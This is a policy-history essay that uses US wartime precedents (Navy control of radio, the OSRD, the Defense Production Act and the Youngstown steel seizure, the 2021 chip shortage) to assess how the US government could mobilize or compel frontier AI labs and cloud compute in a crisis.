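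RCA kept American radio under American control, but the Navy soon regretted how much it had helped the company. By early 1921 RCA and its partners held rights to more than 2,000 patents. RCA refused to sell tubes to competing operators, or to shipowners who did not buy its equipment or services. The Navy had given up control of the stations without securing any power over RCA, and Hooper's private letters of protest to Young had little effect. Congress ordered an investigation of the industry, and RCA did not begin licensing other reputable manufacturers on fair terms until 1927.

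### Railroads and wires

The government also took over the railroads and the country's telephone and telegraph lines during the war.

| Industry | Taken over | Returned | Time held after the armistice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | April 1917 | March 1, 1920 | Almost 16 months |
| Railroads | December 1917 | March 1, 1920 | Almost 16 months |
| Telephone and telegraph lines | End of July 1918 | End of July 1919 | Almost 9 months |

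Like Daniels, other officials wanted to keep control of the industries they had run during the war. William McAdoo, who directed the railroads, asked for five more years, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted the Post Office to own the telephone and telegraph lines permanently. Congress refused both, although it returned the railroads under much stricter federal regulation. These industries were old and familiar, and many customers and shareholders wanted them back in private hands. Radio had few customers or shareholders in 1919 but still went back to private owners, so it is a better test of whether crisis powers persist.

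### How far radio resembles frontier AI

Like frontier AI, radio in 1917 had both military and commercial uses, was improving quickly, and was controlled by a few firms. The armed forces were already customers and were in dispute with a leading supplier over the terms of use. Skilled engineers were so scarce that firms poached them. Officials feared that a foreign power would dominate the field, and they still feared this after the war.

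Daniels's argument from interference does not apply to AI. Two stations on the same frequency could ruin each other's messages, but labs in neighboring buildings can train models without disrupting each other. They might compete for chips in a shortage, but a government can ration chips and leave several labs running. The foreign threat was also different. British investors controlled the leading American radio company, so buying them out dealt with much of the problem. The leading American AI labs are under American control but depend on chip factories in Taiwan, and buying shares would not move those factories.

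Wilson also had clear legal authority to take over radio stations, written into each station's license five years earlier. AI labs hold no license that gives a president the same authority, and lawyers disagree about how much control over them the Defense Production Act would allow.

The patent indemnity might be easier to repeat, since the 1918 rule is still in American law. In a chip shortage, the government could have an American manufacturer build a patented design and leave the owner to sue for payment. But that would not give it the unwritten manufacturing knowledge at TSMC, or the research skill that jhallard thinks a government could not easily seize from a lab. The Navy did get suppliers to share such knowledge, but its hints about taking over a plant were believable because it had its own trained operators and receiver designs. A government that has never trained a frontier model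 would find it harder to make such a threat believable.

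## The Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1940–1947

In the Second World War the United States mobilized its scientists mostly by contracting with the universities and companies that employed them. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency, chose military problems and paid the contractors to work on them. The contractors kept their own laboratories, managers and staff. Their work produced microwave radar and much of the early research behind the atomic bomb, and helped bring penicillin into mass production. The OSRD closed soon after the war, just as the Navy's control of radio had ended soon after the First World War, but this time the man in charge did not ask Congress to make the arrangement permanent.

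### A direct line to the president

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, a few senior scientists concluded that the United States would probably have to fight and that its weapons were badly out of date. Their leader was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Bush took a one-page proposal to President Franklin Roosevelt on June 12. By the end of the month Roosevelt had created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), chaired by Bush and funded from the president's discretionary budget.

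*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes a committee that began with eight members, no other staff and no precedent. At its first meeting, the committee decided to contract out its research. This was radical because the government then paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, and many academics feared losing their freedom if they took public money.

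A year later Roosevelt created the OSRD by executive order and made Bush its director. It absorbed the NDRC, added a committee on medical research, and could pay for development as well as research. Congress now supplied the money. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968) contrasts this with Britain, where civilian research relied heavily on money that came through the military. Bush still answered directly to the president, which helped in disputes with other agencies. The Naval Research Laboratory, for example, saw the newcomers as competitors, and Bush took on medical research only after Roosevelt promised to support him in any such dispute.

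The OSRD spent about $536 million by mid-1946, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) counts 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors in the agency's files, but a few contractors received most of the money. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23 percent and the California Institute of Technology 17 percent. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent, and the ten largest corporate contractors 12.5 percent. The NDRC's leaders expected criticism for concentrating the money this way and accepted it because they thought the best-equipped institutions would get results soonest.

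### How a contract worked

Radar, which locates ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, was the NDRC's largest program. Physicists understood the principle well before the war, but they lacked equipment that worked well at very short wavelengths, called microwaves. In the fall of 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which made such equipment possible.

Project ideas came from the NDRC's own specialists, the armed services or an allied government. A section of the committee turned each idea into a short proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and an expected duration. The committee voted on the proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He approved some urgent requests on the spot.

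The NDRC surveyed the country's universities in the summer of 1940 to find contractors, listing their facilities and staff. It preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and buildings. MIT had a handful of scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was near the ocean and an airport for testing. Work at its new Radiation Laboratory began on November 10, 1940. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, MIT and the NDRC did not conclude the contract until February 5, 1941. Contractors usually started work under a letter of intent while lawyers finished the contract.

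The contracts specified little about method. A contractor agreed to investigate a problem and report by a certain date. The term was short, often six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend it if the work went well. The agency repaid the contractor's costs and added an overhead allowance of 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for companies. Paying overhead was new, and it made it much easier for employers to lend out their top scientists.

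The NDRC chose the laboratory's name to disguise the work done there. The agency's divisions shared with one another only the information their work required.

Patents caused more trouble. The NDRC started with a clause, later called the short form, that let the government decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, often for work close to their own business, and they feared the government might license the results to their competitors. After long negotiations, the NDRC offered companies a second clause, the long form.

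| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| First claim to the patent | The government | The contractor |
| What the other party gets | The contractor keeps the rights if the government chooses not to file | The government gets a free, irrevocable license for military and defense use |
| Typical use | Large university laboratories, medicine and, eventually, all atomic research | Companies |

The NDRC had wanted a license covering every government use, but the companies refused. MIT's radar work came under the short form because the government was supplying most of the equipment and people.

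Getting the new radar into military use took more effort than anyone had expected. The laboratory at MIT had planned to give manufacturers a working model to copy, but few companies had the experience to do so. Firms such as General Electric and Westinghouse sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device, and officers joined the meetings on design and production schedules. MIT scientists then followed the equipment to military bases and the front to teach people to use it. By 1945 the laboratory had grown from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff, and the armed services had bought more than $3 billion of radar, about 20 times what the OSRD spent on its radar contracts.

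Penicillin needed a different approach because the main problem was making enough of it. The OSRD's medical committee had to persuade Merck, Pfizer and other reluctant drug companies to take part, and the companies paid for their own production work. The committee organized clinical tests, passed information between the companies and obtained antitrust waivers. Another agency, the War Production Board, found equipment for the companies and recruited 20 firms to build large plants. Monthly output rose from enough for about 40 patients in 1942 to enough for about 650,000 in June 1945.

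The OSRD also backed a failed attempt to make penicillin synthetically. Gross and Sampat mention an allegation that this slowed the successful program, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug might make worthless.

### Why the atomic bomb went to the Army

Atomic research began as another set of university contracts. Even after its first expansion, it cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. By May 1942 the OSRD was supporting five methods of producing material for a bomb, and nobody knew which would work. The project's leading scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five at once. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and another senior OSRD official, sent the plan to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army do the construction.

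In December 1942 the team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. Its experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so the remaining problem was to scale up production. In the spring of 1943 the OSRD's atomic contracts passed to the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. Groves turned the research groups into "an engineering and production effort" and brought in industrial companies to run the production sites.

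The government also took more control of inventions. Early atomic contracts had used the "long form" patent clause, which left patents with the contractors. Once a bomb looked possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure government ownership, and every contractor agreed to change its terms, in effect retroactively.

OSRD contracts worked well when a laboratory could solve a problem and a manufacturer could then make the product. But the bomb, which only the government could buy, required huge plants whose construction began before the research was finished. Contractors still did much of the work, but an Army officer, Groves, now directed them. Penicillin also moved beyond the OSRD when it reached mass production, though its manufacturers had a civilian market and stayed in charge of their own plants.

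### Secrecy orders

The OSRD could not make anyone sign a contract, but the government could force inventors to keep quiet. A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defense. Violators eventually risked two years in prison, and the law provided no appeal. Reviewers from four agencies, including the OSRD, examined the applications. Any one agency could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would lift it.

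Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the total at about 11,200 secrecy orders, or roughly one for every 25 wartime patent applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, the orders covered more than a quarter of applications at their peak. To measure the effect on firms that received at least one order, Gross calculated the share of their wartime applications in each technology that became secret, then compared their patenting in that technology before and after the war.

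The harder secrecy orders had hit a firm in a given technology, the more likely it was to stop patenting in that technology, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It fell mainly on small firms and firms without OSRD contracts, which often had no government customer for inventions they could not sell to anyone else. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions. New chemical terms from the titles of secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 editions of Du Pont's chemical catalog.

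Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this, because large firms would then have reacted most. The orders did seem to achieve their purpose, since new terms from secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war.

The government lifted nearly all the patent secrecy orders on November 30, 1945, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions. In 1951, Congress passed a peacetime version of the law, with yearly reviews and a right of appeal, which is still in use. It would do little to control an AI lab that kept its training methods as trade secrets, because an order requires a patent application.

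### What the money did after the war

Gross and Sampat tested whether the OSRD's spending had lasting effects. They grouped American patents into clusters by technology and county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then followed patenting from 1930 to 1970, comparing each cluster with its own past and allowing for nationwide changes.

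Before 1940, clusters that would later get a lot of OSRD money were growing no faster than those that would get little, but afterwards they grew faster. Doubling the OSRD's share of a cluster's wartime patents was associated with about 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level.

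The OSRD's contractors and inventions that built directly on OSRD patents account for little of the later growth. Continued government funding does not explain it either, because the effect was about as large in clusters that later received little such funding. Gross and Sampat conclude that companies moved to or started in places that already had skilled people and other firms. The whole effect came from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most before the war.

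The OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the clusters it funded might have grown faster anyway. The similar trends before the war make this less likely, as does the agency's practice of choosing projects for their military use with little thought to their later commercial value. It is harder to rule out that some clusters grew by drawing inventors and companies away from others, and those with little OSRD funding did lose ground. But this can't explain all of the growth, because in the technologies with the most OSRD money, patenting grew over 50 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France.

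### The closing of the OSRD

The Radiation Laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, and its completed projects went to the Army and Navy. The OSRD lasted, at least formally, until December 31, 1947.

Politicians and scientists had already begun arguing about what should follow the OSRD. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia disliked that it had concentrated its money in big companies and a few universities and had let many contractors keep their patents. He wanted a new foundation that would spread its funds across the country and keep the resulting patents in public hands. Bush also wanted a single agency, but one run by scientists and focused on basic research. In his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, he warned against carrying wartime methods into peacetime.

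The debate lasted five years, and in the meantime other agencies took over many of the OSRD's remaining contracts. Medical research went to the National Institutes of Health, nuclear research to the Atomic Energy Commission, and some military research to the Office of Naval Research. When Congress finally created the National Science Foundation in 1950, the agency was close to what Bush had wanted but had a small budget. The armed services became the main government sponsors of research, and several agencies adopted the OSRD's overhead payments and patent terms.

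The government closed the OSRD but kept funding research. At the height of the war, it funded research behind nearly one in eight American patents. That share fell after the war, and its Cold War peak was only a little more than half the wartime peak.

### Could the same model work for AI?

An OSRD for AI would let labs keep their owners and staff while the government chose some of their research problems and paid for that work. The long-form patent clause also suggests a possible bargain, in which a lab keeps its model and the government gets a permanent license to use it for defense. A license that broad would rule out limits like those in Anthropic's Pentagon contract.

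Money would be a much weaker incentive now. The OSRD outspent all earlier federal research by a factor of ten or more, so for many scientists it was by far the biggest customer. Adjusted for inflation, its entire wartime budget is less than one-sixtieth of the Carnegie Endowment's figure for big technology companies' spending on compute clusters this year. A lab with plenty of commercial customers would lose business if it moved its best researchers to government problems at cost.

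The companies that rejected the first patent clause are therefore a better guide to how AI labs would behave than the OSRD's universities are. So are the drug firms that shared malaria compounds with the government but often would not sign contracts. These companies eventually cooperated, but on terms that protected their business, and during a war that had put more than ten million Americans in uniform. AI researchers might feel the same urgency in a war over Taiwan, but they would be less likely to feel it during a long blockade in which no Americans were dying.

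In a chip shortage, the government could offer AI labs compute, which could attract them more than money, much as the War Production Board helped penicillin companies get scarce equipment during World War II. A lab that had no use for another government contract might accept one that came with 100,000 chips. The contract would still be formally voluntary, but the lab would be under much more pressure to sign, especially if the government was also rationing chips to everyone else.

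The OSRD's division between research and production would be harder to copy for AI. MIT's Radiation Laboratory could develop a radar set cheaply and leave the expensive manufacturing to others. A frontier lab needs an enormous data center to find out whether its next model works, so the research itself requires heavy investment, as it did for the atomic bomb. If the government also paid for the data center, it would probably want more control than the OSRD had over MIT.

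Recent proposals usually invoke the Manhattan Project, even when they describe something closer to the OSRD. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The program would rely mainly on multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, though the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, a form of compulsion. Gross and Sampat suggest an independent research agency that the government could activate in a crisis. They were thinking more of pandemics than of AI, but their proposal is the closest of these to what Bush built.

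The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is also modeled on the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, and to apply them to a list of national research problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to collaborate. Like the OSRD, the mission starts from problems the government has chosen and brings in companies by agreement. But it relies on an existing department with its own laboratories, and mostly uses AI as a tool for other sciences. No official in charge of it has both a large budget for outside research and direct access to the president, as Bush did.

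## Korean War mobilization and the Defense Production Act

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. The fighting was far from the United States and Congress never declared war, but within eleven weeks it had passed the Defense Production Act, which gave President Harry Truman legal control over much of the American economy. Part of the act is still in force, and a president who wanted AI chips or data centers for a war would probably turn to it first.

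Truman's advisers feared that Korea was the start of a wider Soviet offensive, so they set out to rearm for a much bigger war. Shoppers who remembered the shortages of the 1940s rushed to stock up, and prices rose. In July 1950 Truman asked Congress for power over materials and credit. Congress added standby controls on prices and wages, which he had not requested, and he signed the Defense Production Act on September 8.

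| Original title | What it let the president do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I. Priorities and allocations | Make firms put defense orders first; ration scarce goods | In force, with an expiry date |
| II. Requisition | Take property needed for defense and pay for it | Lapsed |
| III. Expansion of capacity | Lend, subsidize and buy so that firms would build more plants | In force, with an expiry date |
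| IV. Prices and wages | Freeze or limit both | Lapsed |
| V. Labor disputes | Set up machinery to settle them | Lapsed |
| VI. Credit | Restrict consumer and real estate loans | Lapsed |
| VII. General provisions | Demand information; approve agreements among competitors | In force, mostly with an expiry date |

Several new agencies ran the program. The National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, issued priority ratings and rationed materials. The Economic Stabilization Agency handled prices and wages, and the Federal Reserve set the terms of credit. In December 1950, after China had entered the war, Truman proclaimed a national emergency. He put Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, in charge of a new Office of Defense Mobilization, which supervised the rest. The government froze most prices and wages the next month.

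### Rationing steel, copper and aluminum

At first the National Production Authority relied on priority ratings, but ratings stop working when there are too many of them. If the rated orders for copper add up to more copper than the mills can make, some of them will go unfilled however officials rank them. The government had run into this problem in the Second World War and solved it with the Controlled Materials Plan, which the National Production Authority revived on July 1, 1951. Each quarter, the plan worked like this:

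1. Government agencies estimated how much steel, copper and aluminum their programs would need. The Defense Department made a claim for weapons, and other agencies made claims for civilian industries.
2. The Defense Production Administration, which set the overall production program, compared the claims with the expected supply. It cut the claims to fit and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed part of the metal on to subcontractors along with the orders for parts.
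4. A manufacturer put its allotment number on its order to a mill, and the mill had to treat that order as a priority.

Nobody could allocate more metal than they had received, so the amounts promised roughly matched the supply. The plan also let officials influence the output of thousands of products without issuing instructions for each one, because almost every manufacturer needed at least one of the three metals. A plan to ration compute across the economy could work the same way, by allocating chip-hours instead of tons of metal.

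The plan ended in mid-1953. A smaller system replaced it and reserved metal only for military and atomic programs.

### The steel seizure of 1952

Price controls drew the government into a dispute over steelworkers' pay. The United Steelworkers' contracts ran out at the end of 1951, and the union postponed a strike at Truman's request while the Wage Stabilization Board studied its demands. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise. The union accepted, but the companies wanted to raise steel prices by about $12 a ton, far more than the government's price officials would allow. Wilson sided with the companies and resigned. The union then called a strike for April 9.

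On the evening of April 8, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that any interruption in steel production would endanger soldiers in Korea. The companies' presidents continued to run the mills, but on the government's behalf. The next morning Truman reported the seizure to Congress and invited it to choose another course, but Congress took no action.

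Truman had three statutes available and used none of them. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the government could have asked a court to halt the strike for up to 80 days. Truman had vetoed that act, though Congress overrode him, and the union had already voluntarily postponed the strike for more than 80 days. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed seizure of a plant that failed to fill a compulsory military order, but the government had not placed such orders with the mills. Government lawyers considered the requisition procedure in the Defense Production Act too slow and cumbersome for the emergency.

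The companies sued, and on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. He found that no statute authorized the seizure, and that being commander in chief did not entitle a president to take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. Congress had considered a seizure power for such disputes in 1947 and rejected it.

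Judges and lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its strongest | A priority-rated order for AI chips |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain; Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" | An emergency order on a matter no statute covers |
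| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | At its weakest | Seizing a lab's data center and ignoring the procedures Congress has set |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. The opinion also warned against letting presidents enlarge their power at home by sending troops abroad on their own authority, as Truman had done in Korea. A president who entered a war over Taiwan without asking Congress would face the same objection, at least to domestic measures that no statute authorized.

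The union went on strike after the ruling, and most of the mills stood idle for 53 days. Truman still refused to use Taft-Hartley. In the end the companies got a smaller price increase than they wanted, and the workers got most of the raise.

In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court did not rule on the Defense Production Act's power to seize property, because Truman had not used it. The power remained law until Congress let it lapse the following year. Cecire (2025) mistakenly writes in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* that the Court struck it down. *Youngstown* therefore limits a president who acts without Congress, but it would not stop Congress from authorizing the seizure of a data center in a war, provided the owner received compensation.

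One of the laws Truman chose not to use, the Selective Service Act's provision on industrial plants, is still in force and has no expiry date. It covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, so it would fit an order for chips much better than an order for access to an AI model.

### What lapsed and what Congress kept

President Dwight Eisenhower lifted the wage and price controls in February and March 1953, several months before the armistice in Korea. By the end of June, Congress had let the act's powers over requisition, prices, wages, labor disputes and credit expire. These were the powers that affected most voters directly. The act now forbids wage and price controls unless Congress specifically approves them.

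Congress kept the powers that a permanently large military could use every day. Priority ratings cost the Treasury almost nothing, and defense contractors got used to them. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, according to Cecire. Title III was also useful, since it had helped double American aluminum production and start a titanium industry in the 1950s.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times. Congress has also widened the meaning of "national defense" to include disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the act to speed up deliveries of missiles and baby formula. According to Cecire, the act was used more widely during the COVID-19 pandemic than at any time since the Korean War.

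This flexibility gives each party something to lose if the act expires, which probably helps explain the renewals. It also annoys people in both parties. Some members of Congress objected when the Biden administration used the act for clean energy. In October 2026, Roll Call reported that the Trump administration was putting money from the act into a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (*Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*). In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

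### The act's status in December 2026

The act's main powers are in force as of December 5, 2026, but will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends them. Congress last gave them a long renewal in 2018, which ran until September 30, 2025. Since then it has moved the expiration date three times.

| Action by Congress | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| No renewal by September 30, 2025; the powers lapsed until November | None |
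| Stopgap funding law, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense policy law, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension of the Defense Production Act only replaces one date with another (Congressional Record, 2026). It was part of a bill that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Federal funding also runs out on December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March but had not agreed on one. Such a bill would probably extend the act again, as the last one did.

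If the act lapsed, the government would lose its power under the act to issue priority ratings, but some sections would remain in force. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections without an expiry date, including those that protect firms from lawsuits for obeying orders, set rules for voluntary agreements among competitors, and provide for the review of foreign investments.

The Defense Production Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H.W. Bush used older laws, including the Selective Service Act, to keep military orders moving. A lapse during a Taiwan crisis would give companies more grounds to sue, but it would be unlikely to delay orders for weapons or chips for long.

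Congress is also considering a longer renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The bill would allow priority ratings only for a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The emergency requirement would do little to restrain a president in a war over Taiwan, because the president could declare a national emergency.

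A June proposal to attach the rewrite to the annual defense bill, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), has a more important limit. It would bar the president from controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. A chip shortage after the loss of Taiwan could easily last longer.

### How a rated order works

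The Commerce Department's regulations create two rating levels, DO and DX. When a supplier can't deliver all its orders on time, it must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. The Pentagon reserves DX for its most urgent programs. A valid rated order includes the rating, a delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulations.

The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must accept unless the regulations give it a reason not to. It has to turn down a delivery date it can't meet, and offer the earliest one it can, and a new DO order can't push aside a rated order the supplier has already accepted. The supplier may also refuse if:

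- the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or payment
- it does not supply the item or perform the service
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no outside orders for it in the past two years.

A cloud company that rents out its chips could not use the third exception, but a company that ran its chips only for its own products might. The government could get around the exception by changing the regulations or using its separate power to allocate.

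A supplier can't charge the government more than it charges for a comparable unrated order. It also has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, so a single rating can apply all the way down a long supply chain. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a trillion-dollar company, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

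Allocation goes further, allowing the government to tell a supplier to reserve part of its capacity, to take or stop a particular action, or to limit how much of a good anyone may use. Before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs without serious disruption to civilians. The statute requires this finding only for control of the civilian market, not for an ordinary rated order, although the Congressional Research Service's summary makes it sound like a condition for every use of Title I.

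### An order for 21.6 million chip-hours

Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 AI chips. One AI lab has rented 60,000 of them for 90 days to train a model. Other customers have contracts for 30,000, and the company rents out the last 10,000 by the hour. The Pentagon then places a DO-rated order for 21.6 million chip-hours over 30 days, which works out as 30,000 chips running day and night:

30,000 × 24 × 30 = 21,600,000

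At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour, the Pentagon pays $64.8 million for 30,000 chips for 30 days. The cloud company first uses the 10,000 chips it rents out by the hour, which leaves it 20,000 short. The regulations let it choose which unrated customers lose chips, and it takes the 20,000 from the lab.

| User | Chips before the order | Chips during the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0 | 30,000 |
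| AI lab | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Other contract customers | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Hourly customers | 10,000 | 0 |

The lab loses 14.4 million chip-hours. With 60,000 chips it uses 1.44 million chip-hours a day, so if training slows in proportion, the model is 10 days late. If the Pentagon kept renewing the order, the run would take 135 days instead of 90. The lab would not pay for chips it didn't get, but would have to bear the cost of the delay or rent chips elsewhere, and in a shortage there might be none to rent.

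It would also have trouble suing the cloud company. The act protects a firm from damages that result "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered about 90 airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military work came first. A jury awarded Eastern more than $24 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the verdict. It held that the protection covered informal government requests for priority as well as formal rated orders.

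The lab's best protection would be a rated Pentagon contract of its own, because it could pass the rating on to the cloud company for the chips the contract required. In a shortage, a defense contract could be worth much more to a lab than the government paid for it, and labs without one would have a reason to seek one.

### Money, information and agreements

Under Title III, the government pays firms to expand. It can make or guarantee loans, buy goods, promise to buy them later, or subsidize production. Any single program of purchases and subsidies that costs more than $50 million needs an act of Congress, except in some emergencies. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the act since fiscal year 2020. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. This money could help build chip packaging plants in the United States, but it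 would do little in the first months of a blockade.

Title VII lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. President Biden relied on it for the AI reporting rules in his October 2023 executive order, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Critics had argued that Biden was stretching a law about defense production to regulate a civilian technology, but no court settled the question. The power remains as long as Congress keeps renewing it, so a president could quickly bring back similar reporting rules in a crisis.

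The title also lets competitors plan together under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. AI companies might use such an agreement to share spare compute or warnings about cyberattacks. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 2026 finding by Trump on munitions that closely follows the wording of this section.

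### Could the government order compute, a model or a changed model?

Courts have never decided how much authority Title I gives the government over AI. The question became urgent in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use Title I against Anthropic. The answer probably depends on what the government asks for.

The Defense Production Act applies most clearly to chips, because they are manufactured goods. It applies almost as clearly to computing time, because it covers services as well as materials, the regulations define an "item" to include a service, and cloud companies already sell computing time to anyone who can pay. A cloud company might argue that Congress was thinking of services such as transport and repairs, but that argument would probably fail because the act's wording is broad.

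A lab that sells businesses access to its model could not easily claim that it doesn't perform that service. But the regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, and the lab could point out that those terms include its limits on use, such as a ban on mass surveillance. The government could reply that this exception protects prices and payment terms and doesn't let a supplier decide how the military uses what it buys. The government could also rewrite the exception, since it comes from a regulation and not from the Defense Production Act.

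An order to retrain a model, or to remove its safeguards, would have the weakest legal basis. The lab could argue that the changed model is a product it does not supply. The government's best answer is that the statute lets the president require performance by anyone "he finds to be capable" of it. On that reading, a lab able to make the changed model would have to do so. The lab could also raise a free-speech objection, arguing that training a model to respond in certain ways is a form of expression. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so even a valid order would not stop the researchers from resigning.

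In March 2020, during the pandemic, Trump directed officials to use the act to make General Motors, a carmaker, accept orders for ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with a medical manufacturer, and in April it took a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators, worth $489 million. Because General Motors was willing, no judge had to decide whether the government could force a firm to make something it does not sell.

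## The chip shortage of 2020–2023

In 2021, carmakers that could not get enough chips talked to the White House about using the Defense Production Act to help them. Officials discussed compulsion for much of the year but apparently never used it. The shortage is still the best recent evidence of what governments do when an important industry runs short of chips in peacetime.

### How the shortage developed

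Before the pandemic, chipmakers were already struggling to buy the equipment that makes older kinds of chips, while electric cars and 5G networks were raising demand, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022. In the spring of 2020 carmakers closed their factories and cancelled chip orders. People stuck at home bought laptops and game consoles, and electronics firms took the capacity that the carmakers had given up. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected, and the carmakers had to wait behind other customers for chips. A chip takes about three months or more to make, so even a chip factory with room for new orders could not supply them quickly.

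A series of disruptions made the shortage worse in 2021. A winter storm cut power to fabs in Texas in February, and a fire in March damaged a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, a leading maker of car chips. That summer, COVID-19 outbreaks closed factories in Malaysia, where many companies package and test their chips.

Buyers also ordered more than they needed. Inverse's *White House may invoke a Cold War era law* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on allegations that some companies were buying "two or three times what they need". They may have done so to get a larger share of a limited supply. Suppose three companies need 100 chips each, but the fab can make only 240 and divides them in proportion to orders. Each company gets 80. If one of them orders 200, it gets 120 and the others get 60 each. If all three order 200, each gets 80 again, but the fab now has orders for 600 chips, so the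 shortfall appears to be 360 instead of 60.

Officials could not easily tell hoarding from prudent stockpiling. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had asked its suppliers to keep months of chips in stock, and at first it coped with the shortage better than its rivals.

Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion, or about $26,000 per vehicle. The missing part often cost only a few dollars. Chipmakers shipped a record number of chips that year, more than a trillion, but too few of the kinds that carmakers needed.

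### Requests, and a threat

Governments began by asking Taiwan for help. In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart to ask that TSMC make more chips for carmakers, and American and Japanese officials made similar appeals. Taiwan's government passed the requests on to TSMC, which agreed to favor car chips where it could find capacity. TSMC raised its output of microcontrollers, the small chips that control parts such as brakes and windows, by about 60 percent that year. The appeals may have helped, but TSMC also had a commercial reason to serve carmakers, who were desperate for chips.

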